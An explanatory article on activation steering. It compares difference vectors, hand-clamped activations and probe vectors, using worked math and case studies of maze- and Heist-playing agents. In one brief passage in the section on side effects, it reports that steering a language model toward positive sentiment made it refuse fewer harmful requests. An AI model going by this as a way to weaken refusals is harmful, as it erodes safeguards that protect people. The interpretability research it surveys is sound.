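# Steering vectors from paired inputs, hand-designed activation edits and probe vectors compared

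## Three ways to edit activations and how they are compared

Activation steering changes how a trained neural network behaves by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with the two more familiar ways of adapting a language model. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, and prompting changes the input text. Steering leaves both unchanged, and removing the edit restores the network's original behavior.

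There are three common ways to choose an activation edit. The first is to run the network on two contrasting inputs and subtract the activations, or internal numbers, of one run from those of the other. The second is to study the network until it's clear what some part of it does, then set that part by hand. The third is to train a small classifier to detect a property from the activations, then use the classifier's weights as the edit. Researchers have tried these edits on game-playing agents, image models, language models and robots, which makes the results hard to compare. For example, a good result for subtraction in a maze agent is weak evidence about classifier weights in a chat model. A fair comparison has to start from what each edit does to the activations.

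### Layers, activations and channels

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and outputs a new list. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, and unlike the weights, they depend on the input to the network. A layer's activations form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per activation. In this section, a(x) is the activation vector at a chosen layer when the network runs on input x.

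In a convolutional image network, the activation vector is arranged in grids called channels. The network slides small filters over the picture, and each filter fills one channel with activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. The squares of a channel correspond roughly to places in the picture, so a person can sometimes look at a channel and guess what it tracks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent with 128 channels of 16 × 16 squares at one middle layer, 32,768 activations in all.

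Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep one vector per token. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model that Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used for experiments, there are 32 layers and each token's vector holds 4,096 numbers. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network known as the MLP then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, as in this form from Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, which leaves out a rescaling step:

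after attention: h′ = h + attention(h)

after the MLP: h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at one layer is still in the sum at every later layer unless something downstream subtracts it. This is why steering by addition can work in these models.

### The edits in formulas

Subtraction first. Choose two inputs, x⁺ and x⁻, that are alike except for one property, say the same maze with and without its goal. These are paired counterfactual inputs. Their difference vector is

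v = a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)

and the edit, on any input x, is

a(x) → a(x) + αv

The number α is the steering coefficient, which pushes towards the property when positive and away from it when negative. Any fixed vector added this way is a steering vector, whatever its source. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made one from a single pair of one-word prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while a model continued the words "I hate you because". The model produced a declaration of love with the edit and an insult without it.

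One pair is a thin basis, since two inputs nearly always differ in more than the property one had in mind. The usual remedy is to average over n pairs:

d = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)] = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations on the positive and the negative inputs. This is the mean-difference vector. Papers also call it difference-in-means, DiffMean, mass-mean or, for a popular recipe in chat models, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). The right-hand side of the equation has a consequence that Braun points out: it makes no difference which positive input goes with which negative one. Shuffle the partners and the same vector comes out. Pairing is useful because it forces the two sets to match in everything else, and two unpaired sets with the same balance would do nearly as well.

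For a hand-designed edit, a person picks an activation, number j in the vector, and a value c:

aⱼ(x) → c, for every x

Clamping sets an activation to a fixed value. In the maze agent, it meant setting one of the 32,768 activations to 5.5. Adding αv shifts the activations by the same amount on every input, so a unit that was higher on some inputs stays higher on them. Clamping removes those differences. This is useful if the unit carries only the property being edited, but if it also carries information the network needs, clamping removes that too.

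The third source is a linear probe, a classifier that computes

P(property present) = σ(w · a(x) + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The probe's confidence then rises fastest along w, which makes it tempting to use w itself as a steering vector, the probe vector:

a(x) → a(x) + αw

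Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are a mixed case. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without any labels, to rebuild a layer's activations out of a long list of parts, only a few of them active at a time. Each part, or feature, has a direction uⱼ in activation space and a strength fⱼ(x) that depends on the input. A person looks at the inputs on which a feature is active, decides what it stands for, and clamps its strength to c:

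a(x) → a(x) + (c − fⱼ(x)) uⱼ

The direction comes from training, but a person picks the feature and the value c. Ostermann and colleagues put such methods in a "dictionary" family, separate from families based on differences and on optimization. This grouping sensibly sorts methods by where the direction comes from, but it leaves out the person's choices. A badly chosen feature or an extreme value of c can spoil the edit even when the direction is fine.

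### Exact on its own pair, uncertain elsewhere

Suppose x⁺ goes in and the edit subtracts that pair's own difference vector, so α = −1. Then

a(x⁺) − v = a(x⁺) − [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)] = a(x⁻)

Applying a difference vector to the pair it came from gives the layer exactly the activations it would have had on the other input, x⁻. If the edit covers every position and no connection bypasses the layer, the network must then behave as if it had received x⁻. This holds even if the network has random weights or the two inputs differ in many ways. Success on the original pair therefore shows only that the edit was implemented correctly.

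Testing a steering vector requires inputs other than the pair used to compute it. Take a toy layer of three activations, with a(x⁺) = (3, 1, 4) and a(x⁻) = (1, 1, 2), so that v = (2, 0, 2). If a new input z has activations (5, 2, 0), subtracting v gives (3, 2, −2). Neither input of the pair produced those activations, and if the layer cuts off negative values, as many do, no input could have. We can't tell from the algebra whether the later layers will treat (3, 2, −2) as z without the property or as garbage. Mini and colleagues faced this question as soon as their agent moved, because they computed their vector at the start square and kept using it elsewhere in the maze.

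Averaging gives up exactness in the hope of breadth. Write dᵢ for the difference vector of pair i. Subtracting the mean d from that pair's positive input gives

a(xᵢ⁺) − d = a(xᵢ⁻) + (dᵢ − d)

and the leftover, dᵢ − d, is the amount by which this pair disagrees with the average one. If every pair differs by the same constant vector, the leftover is zero. That is the idealized case from which *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reasons, and in it the mean difference recovers the right vector where other constructions can miss. Real pairs are less tidy. Braun measured their agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles, and found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose training pairs agreed more.

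### Why a probe vector can point somewhere else

A probe's weights can differ from the mean difference even when both come from the same labelled examples. The mean difference describes how activations change when the property changes, whereas the probe's weights are fitted to tell as well as possible, from noisy activations, whether the property is present.

To see how far apart these can be, suppose the activations of both classes scatter around their means with the same covariance S. This is a table whose diagonal holds each coordinate's variance and whose other entries record how far two coordinates vary together. Project everything onto some direction w. The class means now lie wᵀd apart and the variance within each class is wᵀSw. A good direction for telling the classes apart has a large gap for its spread, so one maximizes

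J(w) = (wᵀd)² / (wᵀSw)

Setting the derivative to zero leaves the condition that Sw is proportional to d, and hence

w ∝ S⁻¹d

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. If the classes are Gaussian, no classifier does better, and a logistic probe trained on plenty of data with no penalty on its weights converges to the same direction.

Now put in numbers. There are two coordinates, and the property raises the first by one and leaves the second alone, so d = (1, 0). Both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8:

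S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

S⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

S⁻¹d ≈ (2.78, −2.22)

The second coordinate gets a negative weight almost as large as the first's, although the property does not affect it. The two coordinates share most of their random variation, so subtracting 0.8 of the second from the first cancels much of the noise and leaves the signal intact. The standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.6, so the class means go from 1 standard deviation apart to 1.67. With Gaussian classes of equal size, this raises the accuracy of reading the property from about 69% to about 80%.

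Probe vectors are an odd choice for steering. Adding the mean-difference vector moves a typical negative example from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where the typical positive example sits. Adding the probe vector, scaled to raise the first coordinate by exactly one, moves it to (1, −0.8) instead. This needlessly lowers the second coordinate, which later layers may use for something else. The two coordinates also normally rise together, so raising one while lowering the other moves the activation toward a region where few real inputs lie.

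Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues drew this distinction before activation steering existed, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). They were writing about brain recordings, where people had been treating a classifier's large weights as a map of where in the brain a signal was. They called weights that extract a signal a filter, and the trace that the signal leaves in the measurements a pattern. In their simplest case, one sensor picks up the signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both sensors equally strong weights even though the second contains no signal.

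Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels each. The patterns' correlations with the true signal were 0.96 to 0.99, while those of the raw classifier weights were 0.44 to 0.76. Multiplying a filter by the data's covariance turns it into a pattern. In the worked example, S × (2.78, −2.22) gives back (1, 0), so for this kind of classifier the conversion produces the same vector as plain subtraction.

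A lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that the two directions, d and S⁻¹d, are parallel exactly when d is an eigenvector of S, meaning that S scales d without turning it. This is always true when the covariance is the same in all directions, the case Braun mentions. The lemma also shows that the cosine between the two vectors is at least 1/κ, where κ is the ratio of S's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the example, κ is 1.8/0.2 = 9, so the lower bound is 0.11, and the actual cosine is 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees. In a layer with thousands of dimensions and very uneven variances, κ can be so large that the lower bound is useless.

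Like correlated noise, a coordinate's scale can make the mean difference and the classifier weights diverge. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) multiplied the coordinate that carried a concept by a thousand. The classifier's weight on that coordinate shrank in proportion, even though the concept now moved the coordinate further. They also inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a printed timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and measured the real difference in activations between each image with and without the concept. At every convolutional layer of the network they tested this way, the mean difference was closer to the real difference, but the classifier weights separated the classes better.

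Few probes in practice match the unpenalized probe assumed in the derivation. If training starts from zero weights and the classes are of equal size, the first step follows the mean difference d, and only later steps turn the probe towards S⁻¹d. A strong penalty on the weights or early stopping keeps the probe closer to d. The "probe vectors" used for steering in two papers may therefore point in rather different directions.

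Deciding which vector steers better takes experiments on the same network. Haufe and colleagues were writing about interpreting weights, not steering. Steering depends on how the later layers use the edited activations. Those layers receive the same noise as the probe, and training may well have left them reading the property along something like S⁻¹d. If so, a probe vector changes that reading more than a mean-difference vector of the same length, by 28% in the worked example. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) deliberately steers along the Fisher direction to keep high-variance dimensions out of the vector. The check by Pahde and colleagues and a theorem on worst-case edits both favour the mean difference.

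The mean difference also picks up any other property that differs on average between the positive and negative inputs. Suppose the positive examples are also more formal than the negative ones, and formality sits on the second coordinate. Then d becomes (1, 0.5), and every edit that adds one unit of the wanted property also adds half a unit of formality, whatever the coefficient. More pairs with the same flaw only give a more accurate estimate of the wrong vector. A probe doesn't fix the problem either. Its direction changes to about (1.67, −0.83), which makes the text less formal instead of more.

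Haufe and colleagues encountered the same problem in brain data, where two processes may be active together because the brain works that way or because the experimenter designed the stimuli badly. They warn that analyzing the data can't distinguish these explanations. Better-matched input pairs can, at least for properties that someone has thought of. Some properties are hard to separate even with better pairs. Braun's example is toxicity and negative sentiment, since toxic text is usually negative too.

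### Precision, side effects and transfer

Precision is how reliably and specifically an edit produces the intended change. The average effect doesn't fully measure precision, because an edit can work strongly on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. Braun therefore also measures the share of test prompts on which steering moves the model's answer in the wrong direction.

A side effect is any change in behaviour other than the intended one, including a loss of competence. Braun cites a case in which steering a language model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. This may be because the directions for sentiment and refusal overlap, or because a large push moves the activations outside the range that the later layers were trained on. In either case, the damage should grow with the steering coefficient, so a claim of "no side effects" means little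 unless it includes the coefficient tested.

An edit transfers if it works on inputs, tasks or settings other than those it was made from. Success on the pair of inputs used to make the edit doesn't count, because of the cancellation identity. New inputs of the same kind are the easiest test, and a new task or a changed environment is harder.

Ostermann and colleagues use similar terms. They define reliability as stable behaviour under repeated trials and small variations of the input, and specificity as a targeted change with little spillover. Their generalization is close to transfer. They rate difference-based steering well on reliability and specificity but find mixed evidence on generalization. The reliability rating looks generous, since such vectors work well for some behaviours and badly for others, which is the problem that motivated Braun's thesis.

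One control is to add a random vector of the same length at the same layer and compare the effects. This makes the measures easier to trust, because any large enough edit will change what a network does, and an agent that stops pursuing its goal after an edit may simply be broken. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so it shares almost nothing with the edit except its size. The test is lenient, because passing it shows that the direction matters but not that it is the intended one. In an experiment about honesty, a vector for formality would pass too. For clamping, the natural counterpart is to set a randomly chosen unit to the same value.

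The other control is to change the input itself, for example by removing the goal from the maze or the timestamp from the photograph. This shows what a fully successful edit would achieve. If the edit has less effect than the real change, it has probably missed part of how the network represents the property. Mini and colleagues concluded this when moving the goal redirected their agent more strongly than their edits did. If the edit matches the real change on the intended behaviour but also alters something the real change doesn't, that is a side effect. This control isn't always available, because some properties are hard to remove from the input. It's easy to remove a goal from a maze, but much less clear how to change a prompt to remove the model's tendency to flatter.

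Vector length matters when comparing methods with each other, as well as when comparing them with chance. In the idealized case where all pairs differ by one constant vector, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* found that a trained classifier's vector points in roughly the right direction but is much shorter than that constant vector. Researchers who compare a probe vector with a mean difference therefore need to match their lengths or tune the coefficient separately for each. With one shared coefficient, the probe vector could do worse simply because it is short.

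## A maze agent: a difference vector and a single activation set by hand

Mini and colleagues tried a difference vector and a hand-designed edit at the same layer of one network, an agent that moves a cartoon mouse through mazes that contain cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had trained such agents to study how a network can stay competent in a new setting while pursuing an unintended goal. They kept the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze. When they tested the agent with the cheese in random places, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

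They also trained versions with the cheese on a random free square of the top-right n × n block, for n from 1 to 15. Mini and colleagues mostly used the n = 5 version, where the agent has to find the cheese within a small region rather than just reach the corner. The network has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives a 64 × 64 colour picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for five actions (the four moves and staying put). The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. Small mazes sit in the middle of a fixed 25 × 25 grid, with solid wall filling the rest.

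When the cheese could be anywhere, this version of the agent went to the cheese in some mazes, to the top right corner in others, and occasionally to neither. Mini and colleagues therefore looked at decision squares, the forks where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner. In 5,239 mazes with such a fork, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and more often when the cheese was close to the fork or the corner. Three distances of this kind predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent's tendency to go to the corner also appears in almost all the effects of the edits.

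### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Both edits act about halfway through the network, on the layer with 128 channels. Peli Grietzer, a coauthor, looked through the channels that changed when the cheese disappeared from a maze and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations at the cheese's position and negative ones elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. Mini and colleagues found ten more channels that did the same by inspecting the activations by eye.

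A channel can track the cheese's location without affecting the agent's behaviour, and it can also carry other information. To check both possibilities, the team ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in these eleven channels with those from a second maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, the replacement should change what the agent does when the second maze has its cheese in a different place, but not when only the walls differ.

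Over 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The gap supports the hypothesis, and the 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little other information. The 40% is harder to interpret as a success rate, because the action shouldn't change when the new location lies in the same direction from the fork as the old one, which is often the case, and because a changed action may not lead towards the new location. When the team took activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

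In an appendix, Mini and colleagues report weaker results from a test that averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. Replacing the eleven cheese-tracking channels changed the probabilities by 0.88% on average when the cheese locations matched and by 1.26% when the second maze was random. For eleven other channels, chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels were sensitive to the cheese's location, but replacing them disturbed the agent more than replacing random channels did, even when the cheese hadn't moved. Mini and colleagues suspect that they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. They also point out that an average over all squares can't distinguish many trivial changes from a few important ones. That seems right, because most squares in a maze are corridor, where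 the agent has no real choice, so the figures for decision squares are better evidence.

### Setting one activation to 5.5

For the hand-designed edit, the team chooses a place in the maze and clamps the activation at the matching square of channel 55 to +5.5, leaving the other 32,767 activations unchanged. Real cheese produces a value of about 0.6 in this channel. The team used a larger value because it redirected the agent better, and tuned it by hand on one maze. Since 16 squares of the channel span 25 squares of the maze, the edit specifies only an approximate location.

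The agent often walks to the chosen place and ignores the real cheese. In some mazes it ignores the clamped activation, much as the unedited agent sometimes ignores cheese. To put a number on this, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path from the start to each target square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities the agent gave to the correct moves:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i and t is the number of steps. For three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the score is its cube root, about 0.71. The root keeps distant targets from scoring badly merely because they take more steps.

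In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score over all reachable squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55. Setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 raised it to 0.695. These scores are not the percentage of the time that the edit works, because errors compound along a path. Small gains in score therefore matter more over a whole route. An agent that took the right step with probability 0.647 each time would complete a ten-step route without a pause or a wrong turn about 1.3% of the time, against 2.6% at 0.695. It would reach the target more often than that, since it can recover from a wrong turn.

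The edit accounts for only part of the score. The agent starts in the bottom left and tends to head for the top right anyway, so a target along that path scores well without any edit. With a seven-channel version of the clamp, the score was around 0.9 for targets on the path to the corner and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from the path. The edited agent still scored higher than the unedited one at every distance. Before measuring any of this, a member of the team had guessed in reply to a reader that they could send the agent to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. The measurements are consistent with that guess but don't test the two percentages. Over 100 mazes, the average score fell as mazes got larger, which contradicts another early impression that larger mazes make the agent easier to redirect.

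Placing cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms besides the eleven channels. This is plausible, but some of the shortfall could also come from the edit itself, which puts one exaggerated spike where real cheese produces a patch of moderate values. The team could separate the two explanations by replacing all eleven channels with activations from a maze that has cheese at the target and scoring the result with the same path measure.

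Mini and colleagues looked for side effects mostly by eye. The clamp leaves the real cheese's patch in channel 55, so the layer contains traces of two cheeses. In a variant, the team overwrote the channel with a constant −0.2 except for the one high value. The agent went to the target about as readily as before and was slightly less attracted to the real cheese. Clamping an activation in channel 88 had much the same effect as in channel 55, but in channel 42 the effect seemed confined to certain parts of the maze, a difference one would not have expected from looking at the channels alone.

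### Subtracting the cheese

The team first tried a difference vector. They computed it from two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, both with the agent at its starting square. They subtracted this "cheese vector" from the layer's activations at every step, wherever the agent was. By construction, this exactly cancels the cheese's effect on those activations when the agent is at the starting square, but the cancellation may not be exact elsewhere.

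In 100 mazes, each with its own vector, the edit lowered the median probability that, at the decision square, the agent takes the action leading to the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of heading for the top right rose substantially, and the probability of other actions barely changed. Cheese-seeking increased noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

This is less surprising if the activations near the cheese change little when the mouse moves. In a convolutional network, each activation at a middle layer responds to a limited patch of the picture. Mini and colleagues calculated that cheese in the middle of the picture can affect at most 100 of the 256 activations in each channel, and cheese in a corner only about 25. If no activation responds to both the mouse and the cheese, moving the mouse doesn't change the cheese's contribution, so the stored vector still cancels it exactly.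 By the same figures, this holds when the mouse's starting and current positions are both more than about 15 maze squares from the cheese, horizontally or vertically.

Many mazes are smaller than that, so the cancellation isn't guaranteed. But activations usually respond weakly to things at the edge of the patch of the maze they cover, so the vector may stay nearly correct for much of the agent's route. The result therefore depends a good deal on the network's architecture. A stored vector would work less well in a model whose middle layers mix information from the whole input.

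The team worried that any disturbance of this size might stop the agent from seeking cheese. When they instead added random numbers about as large as the vector's entries, the agent moved incoherently. This rules out the simplest version of the worry, but the comparison is imperfect because a random vector disturbs the entire grid, while the cheese vector is concentrated around one place. An experiment the team ran for a different reason is a better control. They took the cheese vector from one maze and subtracted it in another where the cheese was elsewhere. The vector was the right size and kind but in the wrong place, and it had no visible effect on the agent.

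That experiment was also the first test of transfer, and the vector did not transfer. The same vector did work in a second maze that had different walls but cheese at the same position. Mini and colleagues found by inspecting examples that a cheese vector generally transfers only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position.

The method for computing a cheese vector works on more networks than any particular cheese vector does. Alexander Turner, who supervised the study, computed new vectors for the other 14 networks in the series. He had given 80% odds that the method would clearly work on at least 7 of them, and it worked on nearly all. The exceptions were the network trained with cheese always in the very corner, which never went out of its way for cheese even without the vector, and the n = 2 network, which rarely did. Turner judged these results by looking at a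 few mazes per network.

### A vector for the top-right corner

Turner then looked for a second vector, partly because a colleague had said that one example was thin support for a general method. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more attracted to the top right when the maze had an open path all the way into the corner. Turner opened such a path in a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. (The formula in the main text of the study has the opposite sign, but its appendix agrees with Turner's description.)

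Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner. In one maze where it normally stopped in a dead end, it now reached the corner. Adding half the vector had a minor effect, and adding ten times the vector still left the agent's movements roughly sensible. At twenty times, the agent tended to go down and left. In a 3 × 3 maze, adding the vector had no effect.

Subtracting the cheese vector reduces cheese-seeking, but adding it has no effect. The reverse is true of the top-right vector, which draws the agent to the corner when added but doesn't keep the agent away when subtracted. Turner wrote that he didn't know why.

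One explanation is that each vector works in the direction that changes the activations to those for another possible maze. Subtracting the cheese vector at the start gives the activations for a maze without cheese, and adding the top-right vector gives the activations for a maze with an open corner. The maze already has cheese and its corner is already closed, so adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector may produce activations that don't correspond to any maze. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it accounts for both asymmetries without assuming anything about the agent's goals.

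The top-right vector transferred better than the cheese vector. A vector from one maze attracted the agent to the top-right corner of a second maze, and in a third its effect was closer to "go up, then right". But when Turner added a vector from a 3 × 3 maze in a much larger one, the agent went to the middle. This is probably due to padding, which puts a tiny maze at the centre of the grid, so that its top-right corner is near the centre of a large maze. If so, the vector encodes a position in the image, and that position is the top-right corner of both mazes only when they are of similar size.

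Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The authors were surprised that the two vectors didn't interfere, but they would be unlikely to interfere if each mostly changes activations around one place and the two places are far apart.

### Does the edit remove the sight of cheese or the wish for it?

The team first thought of the cheese vector as a kind of general motivation to seek cheese, in which case subtracting it should make the agent indifferent to cheese wherever it is. Grietzer suggested that subtracting it might instead hide the cheese from the rest of the network, which should work only when the cheese is in the same position as when the vector was computed.

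On that test the evidence clearly favours hiding, since the vector fails when the cheese is more than a couple of squares away. The asymmetry also fits, because an agent that already detects the cheese may gain nothing from more of the same signal, whereas more motivation should produce more cheese-seeking. In two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the vector changed the agent's movements at every square in the same way as deleting the cheese from the picture.

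A reader of the team's online write-up argued for the same view. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels would just erase it from the picture. If the middle layers are still mostly identifying what is in the picture, subtracting there should have the same effect, and the method should stop working only at layers where the network has begun selecting a route. The team tried every available layer to find one that looked interesting, but didn't report where the effect stopped.

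In a few mazes, subtracting the vector and deleting the cheese led to different behaviour, so hiding the cheese can't be a complete description of what subtraction does. The example shown is a 5 × 5 maze, where the mouse is always close to the cheese and the stored vector is least likely to stay accurate, so the difference may be a failure of cancellation rather than a sign of motivation. The n = 6 network is harder to explain, because Turner found that adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in the one maze he mentions. The clamp result also counts against the idea that more signal makes no difference, because a value of 5.5 redirected the agent better than the natural 0.6. But adding the cheese vector once only about doubles the natural value, which may be too small an increase to change behaviour.

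Another reader asked why channel 55 was called part of a motivation when it looked like a belief about where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replied that a motivation has to consist of simpler parts, and that a computation which draws the agent towards a location counts as one. They added that channels such as 42 and 88 seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so they do more than encode a location. This is partly a dispute about words, but the distinction matters in practice, as the reader went on to argue. A false belief about the cheese's location changes where a simple agent goes, but its effects would be much harder to predict in an agent that makes complicated plans. Mini and colleagues agreed, and said that controlling advanced systems this way wasn't their main interest.

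### Why the study doesn't rank the two edits

The cheese vector's fall from 0.81 to 0.03 and the clamp's path score of 0.647 come from different tasks, so they don't show that subtraction works better. The cheese vector had to make the agent ignore the cheese, and the team scored it on a single action at a single fork, in mazes that contained cheese. The clamp had to bring the agent to an arbitrary square, and the team scored it on every step, in mazes from which they had removed the cheese to reduce noise. The cheese vector could also change all 32,768 activations, while the clamp changed only one or eleven.

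The two methods came closest to being tested on the same task early in the project, when Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. This reliably weakened cheese-seeking, but only slightly, and had no other visible effect. Subtracting the cheese vector had a much larger effect, but it changed every channel that responds to cheese, and nobody scored the two edits side by side. To compare them fairly, the team could erase the cheese's patch from all eleven channels and measure the effect at the same decision squares. To compare redirection, the team could subtract the vector for the cheese's real position, add one made with cheese at the target, and compute the path score.

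Each edit can be compared with the change to the maze that it imitates. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as deleting the cheese, while the clamp has a weaker effect than moving it. This comparison is only weak evidence about which method is better, because the cheese vector was computed from the same change it is meant to imitate. The clamp was based on a person's guess about what one channel represents, and it can target locations where the team never ran the network with cheese.

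### From cheese to values

Based on the first few mazes, the researchers conjectured that the same method could substantially change a model's safety-relevant properties without retraining. They called this the algebraic value-editing conjecture. For example, one could run a language model on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice replies, subtract the not-nice activations from the nice ones, and add the resulting "niceness vector" from then on. Turner initially estimated a 60% chance that something like this would quickly change a language model's values, lowered the estimate to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% after further results. Mini and colleagues also acknowledged that the cheese vector might work only when the input contains one obvious object to remove.

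The maze results give the conjecture limited support. If the cheese vector hides an object at one place in a picture, it is little evidence about niceness, which isn't an object and has no location. The love-and-hate vector, which worked in a language model a few months later, is much better evidence because it doesn't depend on a fixed position in a picture.

A later experiment shows that steering can fail when the input contains no sign of the preference. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small agent in a grid with an upper and a lower route to the goal, then tried to make it prefer one of them. They averaged the activations from successful runs along each route and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. Both edits lowered the probability they were meant to raise, from 0.43 to 0.41 for the upper route and from 0.57 to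 0.52 for the lower. A method that follows the gradient of a trained nonlinear classifier also had little effect, with probabilities of 0.45 for the upper route and 0.56 for the lower.

At the square where the routes divide, the agent receives the same input whichever way it is about to go. It has no memory, so its activations are also the same and their difference is zero. The averaged vector is nonzero only because it includes activations from squares the agent reaches after choosing, so it reflects where each choice leads and doesn't cause the choice.

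Poupart and colleagues did better with a vector computed from the actions. For each move in the recorded runs, they calculated which small change in the activations would make that move more likely, weighted it by whether the run had gone the preferred way, and averaged the results. Adding this vector raised the probability of the chosen route to 0.82 for the upper route and 0.83 for the lower. Some of the gain may come from the extra layer, since this vector acted on the agent's first and second hidden layers and the mean-difference vector acted only on the second. The failure of their mean-difference vector doesn't contradict the cheese result, because that vector contrasts outcomes rather than paired inputs. But a preference between two routes is closer to what people usually mean by a value than the presence of cheese is, and no pair of pictures at the fork differs only in which route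 this agent prefers.

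## Key-collecting and obstacle-avoiding game agents

The maze agent sought one object, and eleven of its channels tracked that object's location. When an agent has several objects to collect, its network could use separate channels for each one or the same channels for all of them. Clamping a channel can make the agent ignore one object and still seek the others only if that channel doesn't also track the others.

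A master's student at the University of Cape Town reported in 2026 on an agent that plays Heist, another maze game from the Procgen collection. The agent has to steal a gem that sits behind up to three coloured locks. The locks open in order, so the agent needs the blue key first, then the green, then the red (*EnvGen*, 2024). The network has five convolutional layers instead of the maze agent's 15, a simplification the student took from *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The convolutional layers run from conv1a, which takes the image as input, to conv4a, and three fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) turn their output into actions. Training lasted about 800 million steps on freshly generated levels.

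### The same channels for every target

To see how the network represents its target, the student built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. At every step of a single run, the student recorded the activations four times, with a blue key, a green key, a red key and the gem in turn at the same spot. The walls, the agent's position and its moves were identical in all four versions, so these are counterfactual inputs matched in sets of four instead of pairs.

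The student's main finding was that the same channels were active in every version, but their average activation differed by object. The student found no channels reserved for one object. Over the run, a channel's average rose and fell in nearly the same way whatever the object was, with a mean correlation between versions of 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because most of what the channels respond to was the same in all four versions.

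### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level encodes the target, shifting the level should change the target. The student added a single number c to every activation in a layer:

a(x) → a(x) + c(1, 1, …, 1)

A person chose this steering vector's direction without using paired inputs or a classifier. The test used a cross-shaped maze without locks. Each of the four objects was in a different arm, and the agent could walk straight to any of them.

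Without an offset, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. It took the green key 94% of the time with +4.8 added throughout conv4a, and the red key 52% of the time with −5.8, the highest rate for red in that layer. The agent could still navigate, although it more often collected nothing at the extreme offsets.

Smaller offsets were enough in conv2a, where +0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time and +0.40 sent it to the gem 12.2% of the time. Edits in conv1a sent the agent to the gem most often, at 50%, compared with 3% for conv4a. The student suggests that an edit this early can bypass the learned order of targets because the network hasn't yet combined the objects into a choice.

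The offsets came from a sweep over many values, and the student concedes that it's hard to know in advance which value will produce which target. The best score in a sweep also tends to overstate how well that value would do on new trials. All these figures come from an artificial maze with no locks, so they aren't evidence that the offset would redirect the agent in an ordinary level of the game.

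The student also tried steering towards and away from particular objects with difference vectors, as Mini and colleagues had done with the cheese vector. The student calls these attempts "vastly less effective" but gives no success rates, so it is unclear whether the difference vectors failed completely or just worked less well than an offset that had been tuned more carefully. Position could also be part of the problem, as it was for the cheese vector, whereas a uniform offset is the same at every position.

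### Regions that the agent stops visiting

Maps of individual channels help explain why a higher level means a later target. Activations were strongly negative along the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and returned to near zero once the agent had collected the object there. The student tracked each channel's average activation throughout whole games and saw it jump upwards whenever the agent collected something. In one conv4a channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end.

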